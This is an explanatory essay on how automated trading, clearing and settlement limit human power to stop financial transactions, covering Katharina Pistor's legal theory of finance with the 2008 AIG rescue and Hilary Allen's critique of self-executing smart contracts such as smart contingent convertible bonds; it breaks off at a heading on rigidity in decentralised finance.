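# Human Power to Interrupt Automated Financial Transactions, and the Role of Discretion in Financial Regulation

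## What does it mean to stop a financial transaction?

A financial transaction is an exchange of money, securities or promises, such as selling a share, repaying a loan or moving savings from one bank to another. Interrupting a transaction means stopping, delaying, cancelling or reversing one that would otherwise run to completion. Brokers have long been able to refuse orders, exchanges to close for the day, and lenders to give debtors another month. But computers now place, match and settle most financial transactions, and they place and match them faster than a person can react. Programmers can also write contracts that nobody can stop from executing. The legal scholars Katharina Pistor and Hilary Allen argue that financial systems survive crises partly because people can halt transactions and relax obligations, and that automation can remove that power.

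Their concern is financial stability, which *Driverless Finance* (Allen, 2020) uses to mean a state in which financial institutions and markets work well and can absorb shocks. They can then keep channelling savings into investment, managing risk and making payments for the wider economy. Firms still fail and prices still fall in a stable system. The danger is a failure that spreads until sound businesses cannot borrow or pay their staff.

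### One sell order, from decision to settlement

An American investment fund might run a program that sells 5,000 shares of a company when prices move in a certain pattern. Specialised hardware can make that kind of decision in less than a microsecond, a millionth of a second. STAC's *CME tick-to-trade with Exegy Xero FPGA card*, a test of equipment for trading futures, measured an average of 0.552 microseconds between the start of an incoming price message and the start of the outgoing order, compared with at least 100,000 microseconds for a blink.

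Nobody at the fund can veto that one order, but the staff can set limits before the program starts or shut it down once they see a problem. A kill switch blocks all new orders from a firm or a system and cancels those still outstanding in one step. Slower programs give people more time to intervene. A fund with a very large holding to sell will often have its algorithm sell the shares over several hours, and a trader who dislikes the results so far can cancel the remaining sales.

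The order goes next to a broker with access to the exchange. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires such brokers to check orders before they enter the market. SEC staff guidance on Rule 15c3-5 describes controls that block orders above pre-set credit or capital limits and reject individual orders with an implausible price or size. These checks also run at machine speed. WatersTechnology's *NanoSpeed to Provide Ultra-Fast Risk Checks to LSE* describes a commercial device that checks an order's quantity, value and price in under half a microsecond. The broker's staff therefore decide beforehand, when they set the limits, which orders to block.

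Some brokers have tried to keep a person's judgment in the process. *Market Access Controls*, from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, distinguishes "hard" blocks, which stop an order, from "soft" blocks, which only issue a warning. A soft block gives a person a choice only if the order is held until they respond. FINRA found that some bond-trading firms used soft blocks where the rule required hard ones, so orders over the limit could go through.

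The exchange's computer pairs buy orders with sell orders, taking the best price first and, at equal prices, usually the earliest order. If a buyer is already waiting, the trade happens immediately. Otherwise, the fund can still cancel its order, but only if the cancellation arrives before a matching buy order.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured how close such races are. They obtained nine weeks of London Stock Exchange message records from 2015, including attempts to trade or cancel an order that the exchange rejected as too late. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races occurred about once a minute in each large British share. Around 2011, traders commonly measured their speed in thousandths of a second, and by 2021 they measured it in millionths and even billionths.

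The exchange can also stop trading for everyone. It usually does this with a circuit breaker, a rule that pauses trading in a market or a security once prices move by a set amount. American regulators extended circuit breakers to individual shares after the flash crash of May 2010, when prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour. Orders arrive too fast for people to check them individually. Roytburg (2025) reported in *AI trading is flooding Wall Street* that the New York Stock Exchange was processing 1.2 trillion order messages a day, three times as many as four years earlier. That would be about 50 million a second over a session of six and a half hours.

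After a trade is matched, the fund still owes the shares and the buyer still owes the money. Clearing establishes who owes what and makes sure the trade is completed even if one side goes bankrupt. The National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC) does most of the clearing for American shares. NSCC's *Disclosure Framework for Covered Clearing Agencies and Financial Market Infrastructures* (2026) describes a daily flow of trade data from more than 50 venues, most of it already matched. Once NSCC has validated a matched trade, it guarantees the trade and takes a place between the two sides, so the fund's broker owes the shares to NSCC and NSCC owes them to the buyer's broker.

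NSCC also nets the trades. If the fund's broker has sold 5,000 shares for the fund and bought 3,000 shares of the same company for other clients, it owes NSCC 2,000 shares. After netting, no separate delivery corresponds to the fund's order, so nobody can stop delivery for that order alone.

People can review trades during these hours. The SEC's market access rule requires that a broker's surveillance staff immediately receive reports of executed trades, and an exchange can use its own procedures to cancel a trade made at a plainly mistaken price. Large investors and their agents also check the details of each trade. The cutoff for affirming those details is 9:00 p.m. Eastern time on the day before settlement, according to Lofchie's *DTCC Trading Platform to Accept Future-Dated T+1 Confirmations*. Missing the cutoff does not release anyone from the trade.

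Settlement is the actual exchange of securities for money. In the United States, the standard settlement cycle is one business day after the trade, known as T+1. *Settlement Cycles*, published by the securities industry trade association SIFMA, traces the shortening of the cycle from five days to three in 1995, to two in 2017 and to one on 28 May 2024. Britain and the European Union plan to adopt T+1 by October 2027.

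The shares move between accounts at the Depository Trust Company (DTC), a sister company of NSCC. Outside the market for short-term debt, DTC handled about two million transactions a day in 2025, worth an average of $625 billion a day, according to its *Disclosure Framework for Covered Clearing Agencies and Financial Market Infrastructures* (2026). The fund's broker can still keep shares out of the automatic delivery to NSCC, but it still owes them, and that obligation goes into the next day's netting. When two firms deliver directly to each other through DTC, the receiver can usually inspect and reject a delivery before it is processed. DTC holds back any delivery against payment that would take the receiver's net debt for the day above a cap. If the delivery is still waiting at the cutoff, the system drops it, and the sender can try again the next day.

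The opportunity to stop a transaction ends at settlement finality, the point after which nobody can undo a completed transfer in the ordinary way. International standards require each settlement system to define that point clearly. For a trade that goes through NSCC, delivery is final for the seller's broker as soon as the shares leave its account for NSCC's. It becomes final for the buyer's broker later, generally once it is clear that NSCC has been paid. DTC permits no reversals after it completes the day's settlement. It sometimes extends the settlement day when a participant has technical trouble, but nobody can use the extra time to revoke a completed transaction.

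Finality lets the buyer resell the shares and the seller spend the money without worrying that they will have to return them. Operators can choose to offer less finality. NSCC, for example, reserves the right to take back a credit in services that carry no guarantee, such as mutual fund order processing, if the firm that owed the money never pays.

A fast firm with its computers beside the exchange can go from signal to trade in less than a millisecond, and the trade then takes about a day to settle. Nearly all the time a person has to think about the trade therefore comes after it is made, when someone else already has a claim under it.

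### Five kinds of interruption

Blocking an order is the least disruptive way to interrupt a transaction. The fund may lose a good price, but no counterparty has any rights yet, so no buyer has to give anything up.

Pausing a market stops everyone from making new trades, including people whose orders were sensible, but leaves existing trades as they are. An investor who needs cash that afternoon can't sell until trading resumes.

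Cancelling a trade takes away the gain of whichever party got the better price. Suppose the fund's program sold shares at $10 each when they were worth $100. Cancelling the sale spares the fund this loss, but the buyer may have already resold the shares at $100, and would then owe shares it will no longer receive.

Excusing a party from an obligation keeps the contract in force but relaxes what that party must do under it. A lender may accept payment three months late, or a court may suspend creditors' claims. Forbearance is when an authority chooses not to enforce a rule or claim that it could enforce. This kind of interruption is not tied to a particular stage of a trade, and it matters most for obligations that last for years, such as mortgages and corporate loans.

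Once a transfer is settled and final, reversing it requires a new transfer in the opposite direction. The recipient may agree to send the money back, or a court may order it. If the recipient has spent the money or disappeared, the sender may recover little of it, even with a legal right to the money.

A claim that someone "can stop" a transaction is therefore vague unless we know which of these powers the person has. For example, a firm that can block its own program's next order may be unable to recover the proceeds of the last one.

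### Rules and discretion

A rule decides cases in advance. If a broker's limit is 10,000 shares per order, an order for 10,001 fails, regardless of who sent it or why. Discretion is the power of an official or a firm to use judgment to decide a case that no rule settles, as when a bank officer considers whether a late borrower deserves more time.

A circuit breaker interrupts trading automatically, without requiring an official to decide that the market has fallen far enough. A computer compares prices with a threshold and stops trading when they reach it. The pause gives people time to respond. A trader can find out whether the news behind a fall is true, a firm can switch off a faulty program, and an investor can raise cash or decide to buy.

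Many controls combine human judgment with automatic enforcement. DTC's cap on a firm's debt applies automatically to each delivery, but DTC can use its judgment to lower the cap to as little as one dollar, for one firm or for all of them. With a cap that low, a firm must in effect pay in advance.

Whoever writes a rule has to guess at the future, and the rule will apply in cases they never imagined. An official with discretion can respond to those cases, but needs information and time, and may favour a friend or misread the situation. Market participants can also plan around a known rule, but have to guess what an official will do.

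### Programs that hold and move assets

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep in matching copies. The computers add new entries in batches, and each batch is tied mathematically to the one before, which makes it very hard to alter an old entry unnoticed. Some blockchains are open to anyone, and others admit only approved members.

A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that carries out an agreement's terms automatically. When its conditions are met, it moves assets from one account to another without waiting for either party to act. In *Regulating the Development of Driverless Finance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), Allen objects that this design leaves people no real opportunity to interrupt the contract's performance in an emergency.

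An oracle is a data source that gives a smart contract information from outside the blockchain, such as the current price of a share. The contract acts on that information whether or not it is correct.

Ordinary shares have begun to move onto blockchains as tokenised shares, which investors hold and transfer as blockchain entries. The first large projects keep the existing settlement timetable. Nasdaq's version, which the SEC approved in March 2026, preserves T+1, according to CryptoSlate's *SEC tokenized stock exemption to let equities move onto crypto rails*. In the New York Stock Exchange's version, DTC creates the token only after the trade has settled. But the exchange also plans a separate venue with round-the-clock trading and instant settlement, according to Free Writings' *NYSE Rule Change Enabling Trading of Tokenized Securities* (2026).

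Instant settlement would remove the day people now have to correct a trade before it becomes final. That delay also creates risk, because either side may go bankrupt before delivery. Members of the National Securities Clearing Corporation keep a fund of collateral against such failures. When the United States moved to settlement one business day after the trade (T+1), the fund shrank by $3.7 billion, or 29 percent, from the previous quarter's average, according to SIFMA.

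An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions, such as trades or payments, without needing approval for each one. A conventional trading program follows steps that a programmer wrote, but an agent can work out its own steps toward a goal, so the people responsible for it may not know which transactions it will attempt.

### Margin calls and fire sales

Delay matters most when one sale forces another. Investors often buy shares partly with borrowed money and pledge the shares as collateral. If the shares lose value, the lender can make a margin call, which is a demand for more cash or collateral. A borrower without spare cash then has to sell quickly at whatever price buyers will offer, which is known as a fire sale.

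A fund might own 1,000 shares priced at $100 each, having borrowed $75,000 to buy them. The lender requires the fund's own money to make up at least 25 percent of the shares' value, and the fund can meet that requirement only by selling shares at the current price and repaying part of the loan.

| Share price | Shares held | Value | Loan | Fund's own money | Shares it must sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
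| $100 | 1,000 | $100,000 | $75,000 | $25,000 (25%) | 0 |
| $96 | 1,000 | $96,000 | $75,000 | $21,000 (21.9%) | 125 |
| $90 | 875 | $78,750 | $63,000 | $15,750 (20%) | 175 |

A fall of 4 percent forces the fund to sell an eighth of its shares. One small fund's sale would hardly move the price, but if many funds have borrowed on similar terms, they all sell together and can push the price from $96 to $90. That triggers the next round of margin calls, even if nothing about the company has changed.

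Someone could interrupt this sequence at several points. An exchange could pause trading while buyers look for bargains, or the lender could give the fund until next week. If the price recovers by then, the fund won't need to sell. If the price instead falls below $75, the original 1,000 shares will no longer cover the loan, and by waiting, the lender will have taken on losses that would have been the fund's.

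## Why does Katharina Pistor argue that financial commitments must sometimes be suspended?

Katharina Pistor, a professor at Columbia Law School, set out her legal theory of finance in *Towards a Legal Theory of Finance*, after a two-year research project with other scholars of law, economics and sociology. Economists studying law and finance had mostly examined how well legal systems protect investors, and found that countries with better protection tend to have more developed financial markets. Pistor called this "a theory for good times in finance, not one for bad times" (Pistor, 2013). She wanted to explain why, in bad times, governments and central banks keep rescuing the financial system by departing from the rules and contracts that built it.

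### How binding promises can bring down a system

Pistor starts from the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between measurable risk and uncertainty. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of many fires. Nobody can calculate the odds of a given copper price in twenty years, an example John Maynard Keynes used later. Pistor calls this fundamental uncertainty. A lender who makes a long loan must therefore judge a future that cannot be calculated, and will sometimes be wrong.

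That would be bearable if people could always get cash, because a firm that had guessed wrong could sell assets, or borrow again and wait. But liquidity, which Pistor defines as the ability to sell any asset for cash or other assets at will, tends to disappear when many people need it at once. The fire sales that follow can ruin even cautious firms.

Contracts then make the shortage worse. A depositor can demand her money today, and a lender can make a margin call the moment prices drop, whether or not the debtor can find the cash. Shareholders, by contrast, receive dividends only out of profits, so a company can cut the dividend in a bad year without breaking a promise. Each creditor's clause sensibly protects that creditor, but thousands of creditors using their clauses in the same week can bring down the whole system. Pistor calls this "autopilot to self-destruction" in her short summary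 of *Towards a Legal Theory of Finance*.

Creditors are sometimes more flexible. In *The Law-Finance Paradox*, Pistor (2013) writes that a lender who knows the borrower may defer a payment because the two depend on each other, while an investor who owns small fractions of many loans may not know who the borrowers are. Some funds, such as hedge funds, also write withdrawal limits into their contracts so that their investors can't all leave during a shortage of cash.

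Where no such brake exists, Pistor argues, someone has to release debtors from their commitments or give them money they are not owed. She counts both as suspending the full force of the law. How often this is necessary depends on the financial system's design. If banks and companies relied more on shareholders' money and less on short-term debt, fewer payments would fall due when they were least able to make them.

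### The law-finance paradox

An investor will buy a stranger's bond because a court can make the stranger pay, and large financial markets could not exist without that assurance. Pistor describes a law-finance paradox that she thinks nobody can resolve. Enforcing every commitment in a crisis would destroy the financial system, but relaxing any of them weakens the assurance it depends on.

Pistor's main historical case for the first half of the paradox is the Great Depression. The law then limited which assets the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, could accept in exchange for cash, and it did not intervene when thousands of banks failed. She also cites the German hyperinflation of the 1920s. German courts insisted for years that contracts must stand, and creditors rushed to sue before their claims lost more value. The supreme court eventually used the principle of good faith to adapt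 contracts to the new circumstances.

The second half has weaker support. Governments that borrow abroad sometimes include a collective action clause in their bonds, which lets a large majority of bondholders agree to easier terms and bind the rest. Pistor, citing work by the law professors Anna Gelpern and Mitu Gulati, notes that these clauses had no measurable effect on borrowing costs, although many people had feared that investors would charge emerging economies more for bonds that included them. Investors evidently tolerate some flexibility when it is written into the contract and creditors get to vote. They may react differently to a government that suspends their claims without warning, and the bond evidence doesn't show how differently.

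### Two definitions of elasticity

Pistor uses the term "elasticity of law" for the likelihood that someone will relax or suspend legal commitments when circumstances change. Her working paper defines elasticity as the probability that legal commitments "will be upheld", and adds that the law is more elastic when this probability is lower. The published article, *A Legal Theory of Finance* (2013), instead defines it as the opposite probability, that commitments "will be relaxed or suspended in the future".

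The working paper describes a commitment's elasticity by the probability that it will survive a crisis with its terms intact, so more elastic commitments get lower numbers. The published article uses one minus that probability. For example, a loan with a 90 percent chance of surviving intact gets 0.9 in the working paper and 0.1 in the article, while a loan with a 40 percent chance gets 0.4 and 0.6. The second loan is more elastic under both definitions, but the article's is easier to use because a higher number means more elasticity.

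Economists have long recognised that nobody can write a contract covering every possible event, so contracts have gaps, which courts fill using existing principles. Bruno Salama and Osny da Silva Filho, in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Elasticity, Incompleteness, and Constitutive Rules*, argue that the elasticity Pistor describes is different. A judge who interprets an unclear clause works within the rules of the game, whereas governments in a crisis may change the rules that define the game. In the early 1930s, for example, governments around the world invalidated clauses that promised creditors payment in gold, even though those clauses covered the situation.

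### AIG in 2008

Pistor's main example is American International Group (AIG), a large insurance company. Its London subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, sold credit default swaps, which work like insurance on a debt. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller covers the loss if the debt goes bad. The swaps that brought AIG down covered securities built largely out of American mortgages. Even before any default, AIG had to give buyers more cash as collateral when the securities lost market value or when rating agencies downgraded either the securities or AIG itself.

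Each trigger made the others more likely. As house prices fell, the securities lost value and AIG had to pay out collateral. The payments drained its cash, so the rating agencies worried about its finances and lowered its rating, which entitled the buyers to more collateral. Collateral calls on these swaps totalled $16.1 billion by the end of July 2008. On 15 September, Standard & Poor's cut AIG's rating again. By the end of that month AIG had posted about $31.5 billion, consistent with the $31 billion Pistor gives for the first nine months of the year. Some of this was public money, because the Federal Reserve had opened an $85 billion credit line for AIG on 16 September.

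The credit line kept AIG in business but left its contracts in force, so the collateral calls continued. Pistor writes that the government then acquired all the outstanding swaps at their nominal value of $62 billion. In fact, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York set up a company in November and lent it most of the money to buy the underlying securities from 16 of the firms that held swaps. The company paid the market price, about $27.2 billion. The sellers kept $35 billion of collateral they had already received and agreed to end the swaps. Those two sums make up Pistor's $62 billion, but "all" is too strong because the deal left AIG with about $12.5 billion of similar exposure.

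Pistor names the three banks with the most at stake. The payments to each, in billions of dollars, were as follows.

| Bank | Collateral before 16 September | Collateral from 16 September | Price paid for securities | Total | Pistor's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Société Générale | 5.5 | 4.1 | 6.9 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Goldman Sachs | 5.9 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| Deutsche Bank | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

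Her totals are right, apart from half a billion dollars at Goldman Sachs, but her use of them is more doubtful. She presents them as the insurance shortfall each bank would have had to cover if AIG had gone bankrupt, although the banks could have kept the collateral they already held and would still have owned the securities. If those securities had sold for what the New York Fed's company later paid, a bankruptcy on 16 September would have cost Société Générale about $4.1 billion, Deutsche Bank $2.6 billion and Goldman Sachs $2.5 billion. The losses could well have been larger, since AIG's failure would probably have pushed prices down further, but Société Générale was unlikely to have lost $16.5 billion.

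Another part of AIG's business better supports Pistor's broader claim. At the end of 2007, AIG had swaps outstanding on $379 billion of loans, mostly for European banks, which used the protection to hold less capital against losses. AIG's bankruptcy could have ended that protection and left many of those banks short of capital during a panic.

AIG's problems may also have gone beyond a shortage of cash. The economists Robert McDonald and Anna Paulson found that it ultimately lost more than $30 billion on its protection for mortgage-related securities, and at least $21 billion on a separate business in which it lent out securities and put the cash it received into mortgage investments. They concluded that AIG had both liquidity and solvency problems, meaning that it lacked cash and had also lost much of its wealth. More time would have spared AIG some forced sales, but somebody would still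 have had to bear the losses on bad mortgages.

When a company goes bankrupt, a court normally stops creditors from collecting while it works out who should get what. American law exempts swap holders from that stop, so bankruptcy would not have interrupted the collateral calls. Pistor describes how the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, which writes the standard contracts, lobbied legislatures to adapt bankruptcy law to them. Legislators had therefore removed one way of interrupting the calls years earlier, without automation playing any part.

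People could still have negotiated. UBS, a Swiss bank, was willing to give up 2 percent of its claim if the other banks did the same. The New York Fed would not use its regulatory power to press them or threaten to let AIG fail, and the others refused. Hilary Allen later drew on Pistor's theory to criticise contracts that execute themselves, because they leave nobody the chance even to ask for a concession.

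### What did the authorities suspend?

AIG is an awkward example of elasticity because its contracts with the banks were never relaxed. Kathryn Judge, a colleague of Pistor's at Columbia, explained why this matters in a 2013 debate on the theory hosted by the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Jeremiah Pam's post on the blog, *Sovereigns and Safety Valves in the Legal Theory of Finance*, quotes her remark that emergency lending "can function as a substitute for treating law as elastic". Judge added that the more freely central banks lend, the easier it is to maintain "the façade that legal obligations are fixed".

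Pam concludes that authorities have three choices in a crisis. They can enforce the contracts, relax them, or supply money that no law requires them to supply. Pistor tends to group relaxing and supplying together because, in her view, both set aside the original bargain. In AIG's case, that bargain was that a company goes bankrupt if it can't pay its debts. The Federal Reserve set that bargain aside with an emergency power to lend outside the banking system that it had not used for a loan between 1936 and 2008.

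Pam's distinction matters because the two measures differ in who bears the risk of loss. When a court reduces a debt, the creditor takes the loss, but if a central bank lends the debtor enough to pay in full, the creditor loses nothing and the public takes on the risk. Pistor recognises this difference in *The Law-Finance Paradox*, noting that extra liquidity protects creditors without relieving debtors of the duty to repay.

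Pistor replied to Judge on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. She wrote that if legislators gave central banks open-ended authority to lend, no central bank would need to stretch the law, but private firms would no longer face a hard limit on what they can spend. She regards that limit as one of the unwritten rules of capitalism. Officials would also still choose who gets the money, and she considers that choice political whatever the statute says.

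### The centre and the edge

In Pistor's account, who gets relief depends on their place in a hierarchy. Governments and central banks that issue their own currency and borrow in it are at the centre, since they can't run out of it. The large banks that deal directly with them come next. Households, and countries that have to borrow in someone else's currency, are near the edge. Pistor argues that law is elastic at the centre because a failure there threatens everyone, and rigid at the edge because a failure there usually doesn't.

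Pistor points to the order in which the Federal Reserve opened six lending programmes between March and November 2008. The first helped primary dealers, the firms that trade government bonds directly with the New York Fed, and the last helped investors in consumer loans. Meanwhile, American homeowners who couldn't pay faced foreclosure and personal bankruptcy. Spanish borrowers were worse off, since they still owed the whole debt even if their home was worth less. In Hungary, two-thirds of mortgages were in foreign currencies, mainly euros and Swiss francs, which rose by 40 percent against the forint during the crisis.

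The contrast is real, but it is mostly about who received money. AIG and a homeowner in Ohio were equally bound by their contracts, but the Federal Reserve lent AIG the money to perform its contracts, and no one did as much for the homeowner. The Hungarian case is evidence against the contrast, because there the law was elastic for borrowers at the edge. As Pistor acknowledges, the government made lenders adjust the loans and share the currency losses.

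*Legal theory of finance redux* (2019), by the finance professor Jayanth Varma, offers a stronger counterexample. It describes research by the legal scholar Emily Strauss on lawsuits over mortgage securities after 2008. The firms that had put the securities together had promised to buy back loans that fell short of the agreed quality, and the contracts required this to happen loan by loan. But courts repeatedly let investors' representatives prove their case from a sample of the loans, which helped them win settlements worth millions and even billions of dollars, partly from some of the world's largest banks. When the crisis eased, judges returned to the plain wording of the contracts. Strauss thinks the courts were trying to stabilise the economy, while Varma sees fairness and pragmatism. On either reading, courts relaxed the law in a crisis, as Pistor would expect, but they did so at the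 expense of institutions at the centre of the financial system.

### Is the theory new, and can anyone test it?

Varma had been harsher six years earlier in *Legal theory of finance* (2013). He found nothing novel in the claim that the powerful get rescued and the weak don't, which he thought obvious to anyone who remembers that political economy is political. He also disputed Pistor's view that large-scale finance always needs a state behind it, pointing out that merchants were once better credit risks than kings and that bankers bailed out the state. He thought most of the case studies published alongside her article offered too little evidence.

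Pistor conceded some of this. In her reply, she wrote that almost all the commentators had accepted her framework, the legal theory of finance (LTF), which raised the possibility that it stated the obvious. "Perhaps LTF is trivial," she wrote, "but its implications seem anything but." Her observation about power is old, but she adds an account of how individually sound contracts can together produce a collapse when courts enforce them exactly as written. AIG's collateral clauses are a good reason to doubt the assumption, made by economists who study investor protection, that stronger enforcement makes finance safer.

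The theory is harder to test. Pistor calls it inductive, meaning she built it from observed cases, and she left systematic tests to later research. Some of her predictions are concrete enough to check. In a crisis, lending should shrink at the edge of the financial system before the centre. Over time, firms should try to move towards the centre or become too important to fail, and rescues should grow larger.

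Pistor's claim that law is more likely to be elastic at the centre of the financial system risks being true by definition. She ranks people in the hierarchy by their access to liquidity, and she also counts receiving liquidity that nobody owed them as elastic law. A fair test would fix each firm's position before the crisis, perhaps using the list of primary dealers. Lehman Brothers' brokerage was on that list, and the authorities still let its parent company go bankrupt in September 2008. One such case doesn't refute a claim about likelihoods, but a researcher would have to include it in the test.

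Nobody can directly test whether fully enforcing financial commitments would destroy the financial system, because somebody usually intervenes first. The 1930s come closest to such a test, but several other things were also going wrong then.

### Explaining favouritism without excusing it

Pistor explains why authorities suspend financial commitments, but she does not claim that they choose well. Her theory could be used to defend rescuing the biggest banks, if suspension saves the system and the system's survival depends mainly on them, though she does not offer it for that purpose. She writes that applying the law differently to different people is objectionable under the rule of law, even though it has repeatedly prevented a complete meltdown. In *Law's Elasticity*, which returns to AIG, Pistor (2021) likewise accepts that relaxing the law may seem "anathema" to the rule of law, but insists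 that it happens often.

Still, an official who wants to help a favoured bank can always claim that the system was about to collapse, and the theory gives outsiders no way to check. There may have been good reasons to prevent AIG's bankruptcy, for example, but those reasons don't establish that Goldman Sachs and Société Générale had to be paid in full.

Pistor argues that favouritism also does lasting damage. Banks that expect a rescue take more risk, a problem known as moral hazard. People at the edge of the financial system have to meet their own financial commitments while paying, as taxpayers, to rescue others, and they may reasonably stop seeing the law as legitimate.

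To spread elasticity more evenly, Pistor proposes in *The Law-Finance Paradox* that the law read an "uncertainty-out" into every financial contract. Borrowers could invoke it after an event neither side could have foreseen, and regulators or central banks could invoke it when stress was building across the system. It would give the borrower more time or new financing, without cancelling the debt. Section 313 of Germany's civil code similarly lets a party demand changes to a contract whose basis has changed significantly. Courts rarely apply it, which Pistor thinks is right. Courts would be too slow in a general crisis, so she wants a central body to decide when the conditions have been met and how far contracts should change.

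Pistor admits that some lenders would lend less and that others would look for ways round the clause. Her example also involves ordinary risk rather than the fundamental uncertainty that her theory starts from. She would let a borrower use the clause after illness, divorce or the loss of a job, and she argues that lenders can prepare because they can estimate how many borrowers will suffer such things each year. But if lenders can estimate a risk, they can charge for it in the interest rate. Nobody can build a reserve of the right size for fundamental uncertainty.

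The proposal also leaves much to the judgment of whoever runs the central body. Miglionico and co-authors, writing about the rules that British regulators suspended during the Covid-19 pandemic, recommend creating a framework for such decisions before a crisis begins. A framework would make it easier to check afterwards whether officials had treated a large bank and a homeowner alike. But it would also require officials to describe in advance the kind of event that Pistor says nobody can foresee.

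## Why does Hilary Allen object to financial contracts that execute themselves?

Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University in Washington, objects to self-executing financial contracts mainly because a smart contract can respond only to events that its programmers thought to describe, and nobody can describe them all. She worked for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress formed to study the causes of the 2008 crisis. She accepts Pistor's claim that relaxing obligations has repeatedly saved the financial system from collapse, and she argues that a contract written as code may leave nobody able to relax it.

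Allen made this argument in *Driverless Finance*, first a 2020 article and then a 2022 book. The title compares financial algorithms to driverless cars, which companies test extensively before selling them to the public. She expects both to perform well most of the time, perhaps better than people, but to react unpredictably to rare events. Financial failures also hurt bystanders, since people who never bought the product can lose their jobs in the recession that follows.

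### Speed, complexity and correlation

Trading programs can make and carry out a decision before anyone can object, even when it is an obvious mistake. Allen argues that long periods without trouble make this worse because the people monitoring the programs lose concentration. Faster trading also lets each firm deal with more counterparties, so a shock can spread between firms by more routes.

Complexity makes mistakes harder to anticipate. Programmers have to turn judgments into instructions, and they tend to leave out things that are hard to measure. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold an investment for minutes at most, have a further reason to ignore rare disasters, because extra code slows a program down. Machine-learning programs work out their own rules from data and can take in far more information, but the data contain few crises. Financial crises may come decades apart and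 then happen all at once, so these programs have less chance to learn gradually than a fleet of driverless cars, which meets odd situations now and then.

One program's mistake can cause a market-wide sale if it makes many investors trade the same way. Robo-advisers, which choose investments by algorithm, mostly sort their customers into five to eight types, according to a FINRA survey that Allen cites. A faulty robo-adviser could sell the same asset for thousands of customers at once, and the falling price could push banks that own the asset into fire sales of others. People herd too, but Allen thinks a person can change her mind more easily than a firm can have engineers rewrite a program.

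Trading programs decide what to buy or sell, whereas the algorithm in a self-executing contract is part of the asset and determines who owes what. Allen calls such assets "smart assets". In 2020 they were mostly crypto tokens, but a Federal Reserve speech (2026) describes smart contracts as the building blocks of transactions in tokenised assets generally.

People who draft ordinary contracts sometimes deliberately leave gaps for courts to fill, for example by requiring "reasonable" notice. Code needs a number or a yes-or-no test, so programmers have to settle every case in advance, including cases they didn't foresee.

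### A bond that turns into bank shares

Allen's main example is the contingent convertible bond, or coco. A bank sells the bond and pays interest on it, but if the bank gets into trouble, the bond turns into shares. The bank then owes less and has more equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first.

The contract defines trouble by a trigger, which is often a minimum ratio of equity to risk-weighted assets. Banks calculate risk-weighted assets by counting risky loans more heavily than safe ones, and many large banks use their own computer models to do it. Allen cites triggers of 5.125 percent on many cocos and as high as 7 percent on some.

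Suppose a bank has $8 billion of equity and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 8 percent. A fault then causes its model to overstate the assets at $120 billion. The bank's reported ratio falls to 6.7 percent, even though the bank is as healthy as before.

| Reported risk-weighted assets | Reported ratio | Bond with a 7% trigger | Bond with a 5.125% trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (correct) | 8.0% | Stays a bond | Stays a bond |
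| $110 billion | 7.3% | Stays a bond | Stays a bond |
| $120 billion | 6.7% | Becomes shares | Stays a bond |
| $160 billion | 5.0% | Becomes shares | Becomes shares |

An overstatement of just over 14 percent is enough to convert the first bond by mistake, while the second would take one of about 56 percent.

With a paper contract, somebody has to carry out the conversion, which gives people time to ask why the bank's assets appear to have grown by a fifth. Allen describes "automation bias", the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. A bank employee who trusts the model might therefore still approve the conversion, but would at least have the chance to stop it.

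In the version Allen calls a smart coco, the contract pays the interest automatically and checks the bank's ratio through an oracle. If the oracle takes its figure directly from the faulty model, the contract converts the bond as soon as it receives the 6.7 percent figure. By the time the bank corrects the error, the bondholders already own shares. Unless the programmers included a way to reverse the conversion, only a majority of the operators of the ledger's computers could restore the bonds. On an open blockchain, the bank may not know who the operators are, and it may be unclear which court has authority over them.

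If the bank had issued $2 billion of these bonds, the conversion would raise its equity to $10 billion and its true ratio to 10 percent. But its lenders know that cocos should convert only when a bank is in serious trouble, so they may stop lending to this one before they hear about the error. A quick correction might reassure them, although they would also learn that the bank can't reliably measure its own assets.

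Even the possibility of a reversal can cause harm. If traders can't tell whether the ledger's operators will restore the bonds, they don't know what they own or what it is worth. Buyers stay away, and holders who have borrowed heavily may have to sell other assets to raise cash. Allen therefore worries when the power to intervene is unclear, as well as when it is missing.

She also considers a smart coco whose oracle is right. Policymakers might still want to waive the conversion to spare the financial system a shock, but the code would make that impossible. This is a weaker argument for human control, because cocos exist so that bondholders absorb losses when a bank runs short of equity. If policymakers waived the conversion, the bondholders would keep their claim, and the bank would still lack equity when it most needed it. The public might have to supply the money instead. Investors who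 expected a waiver would also accept too little interest for the risk.

### The value of certainty

The case for self-execution rests on the same reasoning. People lend more readily when they are sure of getting their collateral, and if nobody can relax a contract, nobody can relax it for a favoured bank. This protection against favouritism is a serious attraction, because AIG's main swap counterparties were paid in full in late 2008, while many homeowners lost their houses in the crisis. Michael Hsu, then acting head of the agency that supervises America's national banks, described the promise of decentralised finance (DeFi) partly as "No banks. No bailouts." In DeFi, smart contracts provide lending, trading and similar services without a bank or broker.

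Allen (2023), in *DeFi*, supports her objection with the example of the mortgage securities that helped cause the 2008 crisis. Banks sold home loans to separate companies, which paid for them by selling bonds to investors. To reassure the investors, the contracts restricted changes to the loans and kept the loans out of reach of the bankruptcy courts. The law professors Anna Gelpern and Adam Levitin called these contracts "suicide pacts" in bad times. When borrowers across the country fell behind, the restrictions made it harder to offer them easier terms, and more of them lost their homes. Nobody could tell what the securities were worth, so they became hard to sell, and indebted institutions that held them had to sell other assets.

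This is good evidence that investors can demand more certainty than is safe for everyone else. It is less clearly evidence against code, since the mortgage contracts and AIG's swaps were on paper. Allen claims that smart contracts can be even more rigid. Judges later found ways to relax some of the rules in the mortgage contracts, but a smart contract can finish executing before anyone reaches a court.

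### Rigidity in decentralised finance

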